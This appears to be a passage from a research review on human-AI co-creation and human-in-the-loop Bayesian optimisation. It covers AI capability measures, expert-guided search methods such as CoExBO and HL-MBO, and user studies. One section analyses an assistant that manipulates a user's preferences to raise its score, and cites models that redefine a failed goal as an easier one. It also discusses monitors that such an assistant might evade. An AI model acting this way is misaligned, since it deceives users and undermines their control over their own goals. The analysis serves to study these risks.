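Dutta and colleagues base their case for HAI-Co2 on the premise that AI cannot solve complex expert problems alone. They illustrate this with GPT-4 Turbo's failures on the pendulum software. The model produced a complete program with the requested modules only after repeated prompting, and the program was still faulty. When asked to fix a bug, it edited unrelated code and introduced new errors. When the user replaced fixed assumptions in the code with general variables, the model did not apply the same preference elsewhere.

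Those failures reveal little about the models of late 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's abilities by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Simulating a double pendulum is a much smaller job than a 27-hour task, so it is no longer a good example of something an AI can't do alone.

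But a long time horizon does not mean that the AI can work out what someone wants. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's standard tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that a program can score the results. In real projects, the goal may evolve during the work, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's tasks therefore largely leave out the difficulty that HAI-Co2 is meant to address. Dutta and colleagues exclude problems with a complete specification that a computer can check, and accept that AI may solve many of those alone.

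Records from inside AI companies reflect ordinary work more closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Staff may have changed which tasks they handed over during that time, so the increase does not measure the models' improvement alone.

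Success also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Unclear goals probably don't explain most of this variation, since a request for code can be quite precise. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

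Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while an extrapolation from METR's benchmark gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These lengths cannot be compared directly with the 27 hours above, because an 80% success rate is a stricter standard than 50%. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, which Naam finds makes little difference to the conclusions. If that is right, agents still fail at much real work for reasons other than an unsettled goal, and part of the original premise still holds.

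Judgement may be another reason to keep a person involved. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

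OpenAI's researchers also thought they were still better than its models at choosing promising directions. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, they said people had come up with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. One researcher doubted this advantage would last.

People's advantage in judging whether a research direction is promising may well not last. Later experiments can reveal the answer, so a sufficiently capable AI could learn to judge better than people do. The purpose of the pendulum program is different because it is the user's to decide. If she hasn't decided whether the program should help students with calculations or entertain museum visitors, an AI that writes perfect code for either purpose still needs her decision. It could predict her choice,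 and the prediction might be good if she is already leaning one way. But if her choice will depend on which drafts she sees, the AI influences that choice when it decides what to show her.

Dutta and colleagues want the person and the AI to be equal partners who contribute complementary skills, and they cite the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that cooperation does not guarantee better results. Their argument holds only in a narrower form if the AI can do all the technical work. The person then no longer has to contribute skill, but she still has to decide what the work is for, so she has a reason to help choose the goal, though not necessarily to help build the solution.

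Better AI may also change how she takes part. When writing a program was slow and unreliable, it made sense to settle the specification before the AI wrote any code. An AI that can write ten working programs in a few minutes could let her try them all, and running a program may tell her more about what she wants than reading a list of modules. Her time then becomes the main limit, because she can read a specification in a minute but might need an afternoon to try out a large program. So the levels of abstraction may remain useful even if the AI no longer needs them to write good code.

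### When the AI changes what the person wants

An AI that helps someone form a goal can also steer them toward one they would not have chosen. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that this risk is considerable. They note that language models that fail to reach a goal have sometimes redefined it as an easier one, and they cite Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods for aligning AI with people's preferences often assume, for convenience, that those preferences stay fixed. When preferences can change, these methods may implicitly reward an AI for influencing people in ways they would not want. An assistant can then raise its score either by producing something the person likes better or by changing what she likes. It need not intend to manipulate her, because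 training reinforces whatever raises the score.

Suppose the user wants the pendulum program to be physically accurate. At the start, an accurate program is worth 10 to her, an inaccurate one with an attractive animation is worth 3, and a failed attempt is worth 0. The assistant succeeds at the accurate program 60% of the time but can always produce the animation. It could also spend the session showing her pairs of drafts that differ only in their colours and movement, until the animation is worth 8 to her:

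| What the assistant does | Value by her initial preferences | Value by her final preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the accurate program without influencing her | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Influences her and delivers the animation | 3 | 8 |

An assistant that maximises her final satisfaction will influence her, because 8 is more than 6. By the preferences she started with, the result is only half as good as an honest attempt. Her final rating would not reveal the problem, because by then she really does like the animation.

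Judging everything by her initial preferences would remove this incentive, but it would also mean ignoring anything she learns. Suppose she remembers halfway through that the program is for a museum display, where visitors will only watch it. The value of the animation to her again rises from 3 to 8, this time for a good reason, but an assistant that uses her initial preferences would keep attempting the accurate program. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the assistant can't use them to distinguish manipulation from learning. A rule that requires both her initial and her final preferences to favour a result over the honest attempt would block the animation in both cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the problem of changing preferences may have no straightforward solution.

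Dutta and colleagues accept that there may be no general solution and propose safeguards for their own framework. The person's preferences should prevail when they conflict with the assistant's. A second AI agent, which the assistant cannot manipulate, should monitor the session and alert the person to any change in the goal that the assistant did not clearly communicate. Developers could also write rules for how the goal may change, such as requiring the assistant to announce every change, and train it on artificial examples that follow those rules. The paper reports no tests of these safeguards and presents the monitoring agent and the training as directions for research.

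A rule that gives priority to the user's preferences helps while she and the AI disagree. In the pendulum example, the AI's influence removes the disagreement. By the end she wants the animation too, so the rule has no effect.

A monitor could do more if it kept a record of her original goal. It could detect that accuracy had dropped out of the discussion, remind her that she had asked for it, and let her decide whether she had changed her mind for a good reason. Its designers would have to tell it to look for gradual changes as well as announced ones, because the assistant in the example never proposes a new goal and only selects what to show her. They would also have to show that the assistant cannot manipulate the monitor, which the proposal assumes.

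Announcing changes makes them visible, but a person can still accept a bad change if the explanation is persuasive. A monitor also cannot rely entirely on the person to notice problems, since most people in the choice-swapping experiment from the opening section missed every swap.

Dutta and colleagues also argue that close cooperation protects people, because someone who takes part in every step can correct a wrong assumption before the solution is finished. This is a good argument against letting an AI settle an unclear goal by itself. But the assistant can also influence the person at each of those steps, and an experiment could measure whether the corrections outweigh the influence. Researchers could give everyone the same written goal, have an assistant present the options in a different order to each group, and compare the groups' results and final preferences. If the final preferences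 differed depending on the order, the assistant would have influenced the goal, even if every participant left satisfied.

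## Simulations: expert comparisons inside a search algorithm

A chemist can only guess how much an experiment will yield before she runs it, unlike the owner of a pendulum program, who can decide what the program is for. Even a rough guess can save money when experiments are expensive, so researchers have built search algorithms that use experts' comparisons to choose what to try next. They test these algorithms mainly with simulated experts, because a computer can repeat a search dozens of times and control how often the expert is right.

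### How Bayesian optimisation chooses an experiment

*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 variables, such as temperatures and mixing ratios. Each experiment can take days or weeks and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Testing every combination of ten values for each of five variables would take 100,000 experiments.

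Bayesian optimisation tries to find a good setting in far fewer experiments than testing every setting would take. A surrogate model predicts the result of each untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function combines the two into a score, and the laboratory tests the setting with the highest score. The result updates the surrogate, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

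The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Suppose that, before any experiments, it predicts a result of 0 for every setting, with a variance of 1. The first experiment gives a result of 2, measured without error. If another setting's result has a correlation of r with this one, the model now predicts 2r for it, with a variance of 1 − r². A close neighbour with r = 0.9 gets a prediction of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19. A distant setting with r = 0.1 gets a prediction of 0.2 and a variance of 0.99, which is barely different from before the experiment.

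Acquisition functions differ in how much they favour uncertain settings. Suppose the best yield so far is 68%. The surrogate predicts 70% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 60% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 10. One common function, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction. If the multiple is 2, A scores 74 and B scores 80, so the laboratory tries B. Another function, expected improvement, calculates how far each setting would beat 68% on average, counting any shortfall as zero. This gives 2.2 points for A and 1.2 for B, so the laboratory tries A.

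### Comparisons that reveal what a person wants

In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the person's comparisons are the only data, and the surrogate fitted to them serves as the model of the person's utility. The banner program learned its designers' taste this way.

Many problems are only partly a matter of taste. An engineer can measure a battery's range and charging time, for example, but may not be able to write down how many kilometres a faster charge is worth. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) uses two models for such cases. The first predicts the outcomes f(x) of a design x, and the second predicts the utility g of any set of outcomes. The search seeks the design with the highest g(f(x)).

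This division lets the program ask about batteries that nobody has built. The engineer can say in seconds whether she prefers 400 km of range with a 40-minute charge or 350 km with a 20-minute charge, whereas building and testing both batteries might take weeks. The program chooses the pair by essentially the same rule as the banner program, picking the two options for which the expected utility of the better one is highest. Lin and colleagues prove that if the answers contain no errors, this pair also improves the program's next recommendation the most, on average. If each utility judgement has random noise with a standard deviation of λ, the question's value is at most about 0.43λ below that of the best error-free question.

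The questions also need to be about outcomes that some design could achieve. When the program chose from every combination between the lowest and highest value of each outcome, it asked too many questions about combinations that no design could produce. It did better when it used the first model to predict which combinations were possible.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on problems such as vehicle safety, using simulated decision-makers who picked the worse option 10% of the time. The simulated decision-makers answered 75 questions in three rounds, with a batch of experiments after each round. The method consistently found better designs than the alternatives, except for a search that was given the true utility. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch worked about as well as spreading them out, so a program might need to interrupt an engineer only once. But the simulated decision-makers'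 utility was fixed. A real engineer might change her mind after seeing the second batch, and a program that had already asked all its questions would miss the change.

### Comparisons that predict a measurement

A chemist's hunch about a yield requires a different design because the laboratory can also measure the yield. The program then has two models of the yield, a surrogate fitted to the measurements and an expert model fitted to the chemist's comparisons, and it needs a rule for combining them.

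An earlier method, πBO, asks the expert for a probability map of where the best setting lies. It multiplies the acquisition score by the map's value raised to the power γ/t, where γ is a constant and t is the current step number, so the map matters less as the search goes on. But few experts could draw such a map for a dozen variables. *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoExBO, a system that replaces the map with expert comparisons.

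In CoExBO, the expert first compares random pairs of settings and picks the one in each pair that is more likely to be the best. The program fits a Gaussian process to these choices, scores each setting by the expert's predicted preference for it over the others, and converts the scores to the scale of the experiment's results. At each step it proposes two candidates, one based on the surrogate alone and one based on a mixture of the surrogate and the preference model. The expert sees an explanation of each candidate and picks one, the laboratory runs it, and the program updates both models.

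The mixture is a weighted average:

mixed prediction = w × expert model's prediction + (1 − w) × surrogate's prediction

w = s / (p + g t² s + s)

Here s is the surrogate's variance, p is the expert model's variance, g sets how fast the expert's influence decays, and t is the step. Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, reuse this rule in a system called HL-MBO, with g = 0.1. The table shows how the weight changes if s = 1 and p = 0.25 throughout. The last column gives the mixed prediction for a setting that the expert model puts at 90 and the surrogate at 60:

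| Step | Expert's weight | Mixed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 82 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 78 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 74 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 68 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 63 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 60 |

In a real search, the surrogate becomes more certain near the settings the laboratory has tried, so the expert's weight falls faster there. If s were 0.1 instead of 1, the weight at the first step would be only 0.28.

The variance p measures the uncertainty in the program's estimate of the expert's belief, not whether the belief is true. An expert who consistently favours the wrong region can get the same low p, and therefore the same high weight, as one who consistently favours the right region.

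The mixture is also always less uncertain than the surrogate alone, because the rule treats the hunch as independent evidence. In the example, the variance at the first step falls from 1 to 0.26. If the expert wrongly dismisses a region, the region's predicted value drops, and so does the uncertainty that might have led the search there. CoExBO's other candidate, which ignores the hunch, offers some protection only if the expert picks it.

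### No harm in the long run

Adachi and colleagues give CoExBO a no-harm guarantee. Even if the expert's choices are as bad as possible, the search eventually behaves like ordinary Bayesian optimisation, because the t² in the formula pushes the expert's weight towards zero whatever she believes. With the numbers above, the weight falls to 0.001 by step 100. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues state that they also use "no-harm" to mean this long-run behaviour.

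But a fusion laboratory may be able to run only ten experiments. In the example, the expert's weights add up to 3.1 over the first ten steps and would add up to only 4.0 over an endless search, so about 77% of her total influence falls within those ten steps.

Suppose bad advice wastes three experiments and has no further effect. The guarantee holds for a search with 1,000 experiments and for a search with ten, but the waste is 0.3% of the first budget and 30% of the second. If the shorter search would have found the best setting on its ninth experiment without advice, it now needs twelve, two more than its budget allows.

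Adachi and colleagues also prove a bound on the regret of a single step, where regret is the gap between the best possible result and the result of the chosen setting. The bound expresses regret with the expert's help as a multiple of regret without it. This multiple is below one when the expert's belief is good, but a bad belief adds a term for the error it introduces, so the bound no longer rules out harm in the early steps.

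A laboratory could reduce the risk by raising g. With g = 1, the expert's weight would start at 0.44 and fall to 0.10 by the third step. But the weight would fall by the same amount whether the expert is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't account for accuracy.

### Two physicists and a simulated laser

HL-MBO is designed for inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress and heat a small pellet of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The energy released depends heavily on how the laser's power changes during a pulse of about three billionths of a second, and five numbers control the shape of that pulse. A facility can typically fire 5 to 10 shots a day, on only a few experimental days a year.

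Luna Gutierrez and colleagues made three main changes to CoExBO. They replaced the Gaussian process surrogate with a neural network trained on related problems, so it starts with some information about what good pulses look like. They replaced the upper confidence bound with expected improvement. They also let experts name promising ranges for the variables. The program draws the pairs for comparison from those ranges instead of the whole search space, though the search itself can still go outside them.

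Two physicists provided 100 comparisons in about an hour, or roughly one every 36 seconds. Each comparison took much longer than a banner designer's click but used far fewer resources than a laser shot. During the search, two experts chose between candidates the program proposed.

The target was a physics simulator called LILAC, not a real laser. The researchers generated 50,000 pulses for it and created several versions of the problem by changing its assumptions about how the fuel responds to pressure. They trained the surrogate on two versions and ran the search on a different one. This imitates the mismatch between a simulation and a real experiment, but the experiment may differ from LILAC in ways that no version included.

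Each search started with one result and could run ten more trials. HL-MBO reached the optimum in 4 trials, compared with 9 for the other methods. One of these used the same type of surrogate without an expert, and another combined that surrogate with CoExBO's original acquisition function. The gain therefore seems to depend on the combination, not on the new surrogate or the expert's advice alone.

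These results come from five runs with different random starting points, so they show how much the outcome varies with the starting point, but not how much it would vary with other physicists. The study suggests that the physicists and the AI did better together than the AI alone, at least in the simulator. It can't show synergy, because it had no condition in which physicists chose the pulses without the program.

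On the other five problems, all the experts were simulated. Three involved tuning machine-learning programs, one superconductors and one drug-like molecules. To decide which of two settings was better, the simulated expert added random noise to the true value of each and picked the one with the higher result. HL-MBO had the lowest regret on all five problems.

The simulated experts also had a large advantage over real ones. To imitate the ranges that physicists name, the researchers divided the search space into slices of 100 settings and gave the program the slice that contained the best setting. Few real experts could reliably identify that slice for a molecule described by 2,048 numbers.

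### How accurate the expert has to be

Luna Gutierrez and colleagues varied the accuracy of the simulated comparisons. On most problems, experts who were right 75% or 100% of the time helped the search more than experts who guessed at random (50% accuracy). Even 75% accuracy often brought a clear benefit. In all three conditions, however, the pairs came from a good slice.

In a separate test, they gave the program the worst slice instead of the best. This adversarial hint made HL-MBO's results worse, but they were still better than CoExBO's and on most problems matched those of NAP, a strong method that works without an expert. This is encouraging, but HL-MBO is a better method than NAP, so matching NAP's results doesn't show that the hint did no harm. A direct test would compare HL-MBO given this hint with HL-MBO in the mode that ignores the expert. The hint was also adversarial only about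 where to look. No condition had an expert who was right less than half the time, as someone with a firmly held wrong theory might be.

Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, compared the search with each simulated expert to the same search without one. They made the expert's errors more realistic by basing its answers on a smoothly distorted version of the true function, rather than adding separate noise to each answer, so that it made similar mistakes about similar settings. They set the distortion to produce accuracies from 50% to 90%, asked 100 questions before the search and then ran 50 experiments.

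Experts who were right 50% of the time made the search worse than having no expert. With experts who were right at least 60% of the time, the final results were at least as good as without an expert, and the largest gains came early in the search. At 80% accuracy, the search was between 1 (no speed-up) and 25 times as fast, depending on the test function.

Part of the harm at 50% may come from how long the program relies on the expert. Its training combines errors on the expert's answers with errors on the experimental results. The expert's share starts at 50% and is still 39% at the tenth experiment. In the example above, CoExBO's rule would have reduced the expert's weight to 9% by then, although the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

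Huang and colleagues also ran a memory experiment with eight students. Each student studied plots of a function with two variables for two minutes, then answered 25 questions from memory about which of two points had the higher value. Average accuracy on the three functions was 71.5%, 70% and 76.5%, with individual scores from 52% to 88%. With these answers, the program found good values faster than ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

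So people with imperfect knowledge can give answers accurate enough to help. But the students had seen the correct function and forgotten parts of it, so a student who forgot where a peak was might still point somewhere nearby. An expert's knowledge can be wrong from the start. A chemist with a mistaken theory of a reaction, for example, could be confidently wrong about a whole family of catalysts.

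*Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties* (A V, Shilton and colleagues, 2024) asks the expert to compare designs on individual properties rather than overall. One of its examples is a spacecraft shield with two plates, where the first should shatter incoming debris and the second should absorb the fragments. The engineer says which shield shatters debris better and which absorbs it better, and the program adds its estimates of these properties to the surrogate's inputs. The experiments then show how each property relates to the result, so an engineer who overestimates the importance of shattering can still help if she can tell which shield does it better.

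Their safeguard, which doesn't depend on the number of steps, is a second surrogate that ignores the expert. At each step, the program uses whichever surrogate better predicts held-out results, so it can keep using a good expert's answers and drop a bad expert early. On three test functions, the method beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation even when the researchers reversed 30% of the answers or chose properties that had little to do with the result.

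Those tests allowed between 15 and 55 experiments. A V and colleagues acknowledge that results may be worse in the first rounds, until the second surrogate takes over. With only ten experiments, the program would have very few results to hold back, and it might use most of the ten before it could detect that the expert was wrong.

### When to ask, and at what price

CoExBO waits for the expert at every step, which is awkward in a laboratory where robots run experiments around the clock. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, simulated an expert who gives feedback only occasionally. At each step there was a 10% chance that three new comparisons would arrive, and the search continued without waiting for them. The expert provided fewer than 100 comparisons on average, but they clearly improved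 searches that used a Gaussian process on all four test functions.

These experts preferred whichever setting was closer to the true optimum, so they effectively knew the answer. Their advice still made the search worse on one function when the surrogate was a neural network. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect this happened because the weight given to the expert's advice stayed fixed throughout the search, and they recommend reducing it as results come in.

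Other methods ask for advice only at the start. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) rightly points out that one of them, ColaBO, can't use anything that a language model in the expert's role works out later. The paper considers this less of a problem with human experts, whose views it describes as typically stable. That seems doubtful when the results are surprising. A physicist who has just seen three promising pulses fail would probably answer some of the earlier questions differently.

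In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) let the program choose when to ask the expert for a comparison. Their method treats a comparison as a low-cost, noisy measurement of the quantity that the experiment measures, and uses both kinds of data to update a single surrogate model. At each step, the program estimates how much another experiment or another comparison would improve its final recommendation, divides each estimate by that option's cost, and chooses the option with the higher result.

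On a test function with six variables and a budget of 150 units, the share spent on comparisons rose as experiments became more expensive:

| Cost of an experiment | Cost of a comparison | Share of budget spent on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 1 | 36% |
| 20 | 1 | 41% |

In the last row, the program's budget allowed about 62 comparisons and only four experiments. When one experiment used as much of the budget as five comparisons, comparisons took up 95% of the first quarter of the budget and 4% of the last quarter. A search that used only comparisons also improved quickly at first, but then levelled off. When the comparisons were much noisier, their share of the first quarter of the budget fell to 31%.

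The method beat every version of CoExBO that Haltia and colleagues tested. Some of those versions asked 50 or 100 questions before the search, which used one third to two thirds of the budget. This part of the disadvantage would almost disappear in a fusion laboratory, where an hour of a physicist's time costs far less than a shot.

Haltia and colleagues note that their model treats any difference between the expert's beliefs and the truth as random noise. This matters more here than in CoExBO because no schedule reduces the expert's influence. If she is consistently wrong about a region, each further comparison makes the surrogate more certain of the mistake until an experiment in that region contradicts it, and the surrogate may make the search unlikely to run such an experiment.

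### What simulated experts leave out

In most of these tests, the simulated expert is the true function plus random noise. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues describe their version as a way to compare methods under consistent conditions, not as a full imitation of real judgement. That use is reasonable, but the simulation leaves out several kinds of mistakes real experts make.

One is a bias that experts share. If a program asks 21 physicists the same question and each has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only 2.6% of the time. But if all 21 learned from the same faulty simulation, they may all give the same wrong answer. Huang's distorted functions make one expert's mistakes correlated, but they don't test whether several experts make the same mistakes.

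Simulated experts don't get tired either. Huang and colleagues asked their students only 25 questions, partly to avoid boring them, but asked their simulated experts 100. Someone who gets 90% of the first 50 questions right and 60% of the next 50 has the same average as someone who is right 75% of the time throughout. But the later questions are meant to settle whatever the earlier ones left unclear, and the tired expert would give her worst answers to those.

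Real experts can also be swayed by what the program shows them. CoExBO displays the surrogate's predictions before the expert chooses between two candidates and then uses her choice to update the expert model. If she simply follows the predictions, the mixture counts the same data twice and becomes more certain without any new information. A simulated expert's choices don't depend on what the program displays, so these simulations can't show whether the explanations improve people's choices or merely bring them closer to the program's.

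Finally, an expert may answer strategically. Suppose a chemist wants the laboratory to test a particular compound because she needs the result for a paper. If she knows that the weight given to her answers will fall from 0.74 to 0.09 within ten steps, she has a reason to promote that compound early, whether or not she thinks it is the best. Kristiadi and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which experts preferred settings far from the optimum. The search moved towards those settings, and moved further when feedback arrived more often. The researchers saw this as a useful way for chemists to impose requirements, such as a molecule being easy to make, but an expert with a private aim could move the search in the same way.

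Developers can make simulated experts more realistic by building them from real people's answers. In their drug discovery tests, Kristiadi and colleagues used a model trained on the preferences of 35 medicinal chemists. Such a model can reproduce a bias the chemists share, but it won't reproduce the effects of fatigue over a long series of questions.

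## Studies of designers and scientists steering a search

Real people sometimes lose interest in the result or try to outwit the program, which simulated experts never do. Measuring how much this matters requires experiments with real people. These experiments are far smaller than the simulations, and in many of them people gave the program input other than comparisons.

### Designers who followed an optimiser

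Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, asked 40 novice designers, mostly master's students, to tune a technique for touching distant objects in virtual reality. Near the body, the virtual hand moves exactly with the real one. Once the real hand is farther than D from the shoulder, the virtual hand moves ahead of it by k(r − D)², where r is the real hand's distance from the shoulder. The designers chose D, k, and the timing and strength of a vibration that signals contact, aiming for fast touches with as little overshoot past the target as possible.

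Half of the designers, chosen at random, set the four values themselves with sliders. They had up to an hour, and could try a setting casually or run a formal test of 36 touches. The other half formally tested 40 settings. The first ten were random, and Bayesian optimisation chose the other 30 based on the designers' speed and accuracy in earlier tests. These designers then picked three favourites from the settings with the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy. Their preferences had almost no influence on the outcome, because the optimiser did not use them and there were only 3.3 such settings to pick from on average.

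| | Designer in charge | Optimiser in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Average overshoot | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Average time per touch | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms |
| Time spent on the design | 52 min | 78 min |
| Settings tried | 271 | 40 |
| Rating of support for creativity (out of 100) | 75 | 65 |

The optimiser's 40 settings covered about 1.5 times as many regions of the design space as the 271 settings designers chose themselves. Six of the designers who worked alone said they spent most of their time refining an early idea, and some knew they had left many alternatives untried.

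The difference in overshoot was statistically significant. The averages and spreads suggest that the difference in time only just missed significance, so part of the gain may have come from trading speed for accuracy. Practice may also have helped the optimiser group, which made 1,440 touches in formal tests against about 450 for the other group, since each designer's own touches determined the final score. Having new people test everyone's final settings would show how much of the improvement came from the designs.

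The designers who followed the optimiser reported less mental effort, but also much less agency and ownership. One wanted a smaller gap between the vibration and the touch but had no way to ask for it. Another said, "I wish I can just tell the AI I don't like it." The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the final designs or their confidence in them, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

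Chan and colleagues conclude that this kind of optimisation can support novices where agency isn't critical. They also suggest letting designers give the search a direction, or keeping the optimiser in the background until the designer wants a suggestion. Either change would probably restore some agency, but it might also bring back the narrow searching that the optimiser prevented. The study had no condition that tested this.

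### Answers meant to steer

In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020), 21 participants helped a program find the highest point of a curve that only they could see. At each step the program picked a position and prompted the participant to enter the curve's height there with a slider, while the screen showed the program's current estimate of the whole curve and how uncertain that estimate was. As a baseline, the researchers ran standard Bayesian optimisation on the same curves with the true heights as answers.

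The participants reached higher points than the baseline, and sooner. Nineteen of the 21 outperformed it on average. Of the other two, one had not understood the task and the other had sometimes answered at random.

The participants achieved this by giving false answers. A literal answer reports the height of the curve, while a strategic answer gives whatever height will make the program search the right place next. For example, suppose a program uses a Gaussian process that starts with a prediction of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, and adds two standard deviations to each prediction. The program queries the left edge of the curve, where the true height is 0.2. The highest peak is farther right, at a point that has a correlation of 0.6 with the left edge.

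If the participant answers 0.2, the peak scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.72. Distant regions score about 2, so the program looks there instead. If the participant answers 1.5, the peak scores 0.6 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.5, the highest score on the curve, so the program tests it next. The lie does not inflate the participant's result, because the researchers scored each search by the true height of the points it tested.

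Moderate exaggeration seemed to work best. The average distortion was about 20 on a scale where 100 was the most the screen allowed. Participants who knew more about Bayesian optimisation improved faster, although they ended with similar scores. People steered much worse in a small pilot that did not display the program's estimates. A display that helps people understand a program may therefore also help them manipulate it.

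The experiment shows that an optimiser can improve its results while its model gets worse. A laboratory that later reused the model, say to predict what happens when the temperature drifts, would be relying on the exaggerated answers. The experiment does not show that a person and an optimiser do better together than the person alone, since anyone who can see the curve could point to the peak.

Chemical engineers behaved similarly in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2024), a study in which they chose the next experiment from a short menu. One participant picked an option that he or she expected to fail, "to stop it getting recommended". Another wanted "to see more of that type of profile". A Bradley-Terry model would have counted the first choice as a preference for a setting the participant disliked. The program in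 this study learned only from the result of the chosen experiment, so the strategic choice used up one experiment but left the model accurate.

### Engineers who help most at the start

Six chemical engineering postgraduates took part in that study, and both of their tasks were computer simulations. In one they designed a coiled tube reactor with five variables. In the other, eight variables controlled the light and nitrogen for a culture of cyanobacteria that makes the pigment phycocyanin. At each of 32 steps the program offered several distinct experiments, including the one that standard Bayesian optimisation would have run. The participants saw a prediction and a picture of each before choosing. The comparison group was 32 runs of standard Bayesian optimisation without a person.

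On average, the searches with a person did better than the automatic search on both tasks. In the reactor task, their lead shrank as the search went on. In the cyanobacteria task, much of their lead came from the start, because participants could choose up to eight of the initial experiments. They mostly tried simple patterns, such as constant light or a steadily rising feed, and these beat random ones. Savage and del Rio Chanona could have separated the benefit of these initial choices from the benefit of later guidance by giving the automatic search the same starting experiments.

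The study also needed a control that picked from the menu at random. In the researchers' simulations with two variables and no measurement noise, a simulated person had to pick the best of four options 75% of the time to beat standard Bayesian optimisation. When the noise reached 10% of the function's range, picking at random was enough to beat it. Some of the benefit of asking an engineer may therefore come from the variety the menu adds rather than from the engineer's judgement.

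Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, built a virtual game in which engineers and Bayesian optimisation algorithms each tried to develop, at low cost, a plasma process for making chips. Here too, people did best in the early stages, and the algorithms were more efficient later.

These engineers picked the machine settings themselves instead of comparing options chosen by a program, so they could go straight to a region that a program had not suggested. But according to Savage and del Rio Chanona, the engineers often changed only one or two variables at a time, which may have slowed them down later.

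Suppose, for example, that the quality of a chip is x + y − 3(x − y)², where x and y are two settings. At x = y = 1 the quality is 2. Raising only one of them to 2 lowers the quality to 0, so an engineer who changes one setting at a time will conclude that both are already right. Raising both to 2 gives a quality of 4. An algorithm that varies all the settings together can find such combinations.

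Engineers can begin the search and let an algorithm finish it. CoExBO and HL-MBO work similarly, shrinking the expert weights with every step. The best time for the handover depends on how much the engineers know about the particular process, which a fixed schedule can't take into account.

*A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shows an expert candidate recipes for a cell culture, with each recipe's predicted output, uncertainty, probability of meeting a purity target, and sensitivity to small errors in the settings. The expert sets minimum requirements and chooses from the recipes that meet them. In the paper's worked example, the expert accepts a 60% chance of meeting the purity target early on and demands 90% after six rounds. Such requirements convey information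 that a comparison of two recipes would not, and the expert can tighten them as the model improves.

Stricker and colleagues tested their method's performance with four simulated personalities rather than human experts, running each from five random starts. The simulated "expert" did best, but it always picked the candidate with the best true result, which no real person could know. The runner-up always picked the candidate with the highest predicted result, which requires no expertise. The gap between the two gives a rough idea of how much an expert could add by choosing well among the candidates offered. Stricker and colleagues say they did not design the method to outperform Bayesian optimisation.

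### Judging molecules and microscope data

A choice between two options gives little information when a problem has many variables. *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the person move one variable along its whole range and stop at the best value. Someone who picks the best of 36 possible angles ranks that angle above 35 others with a single answer.

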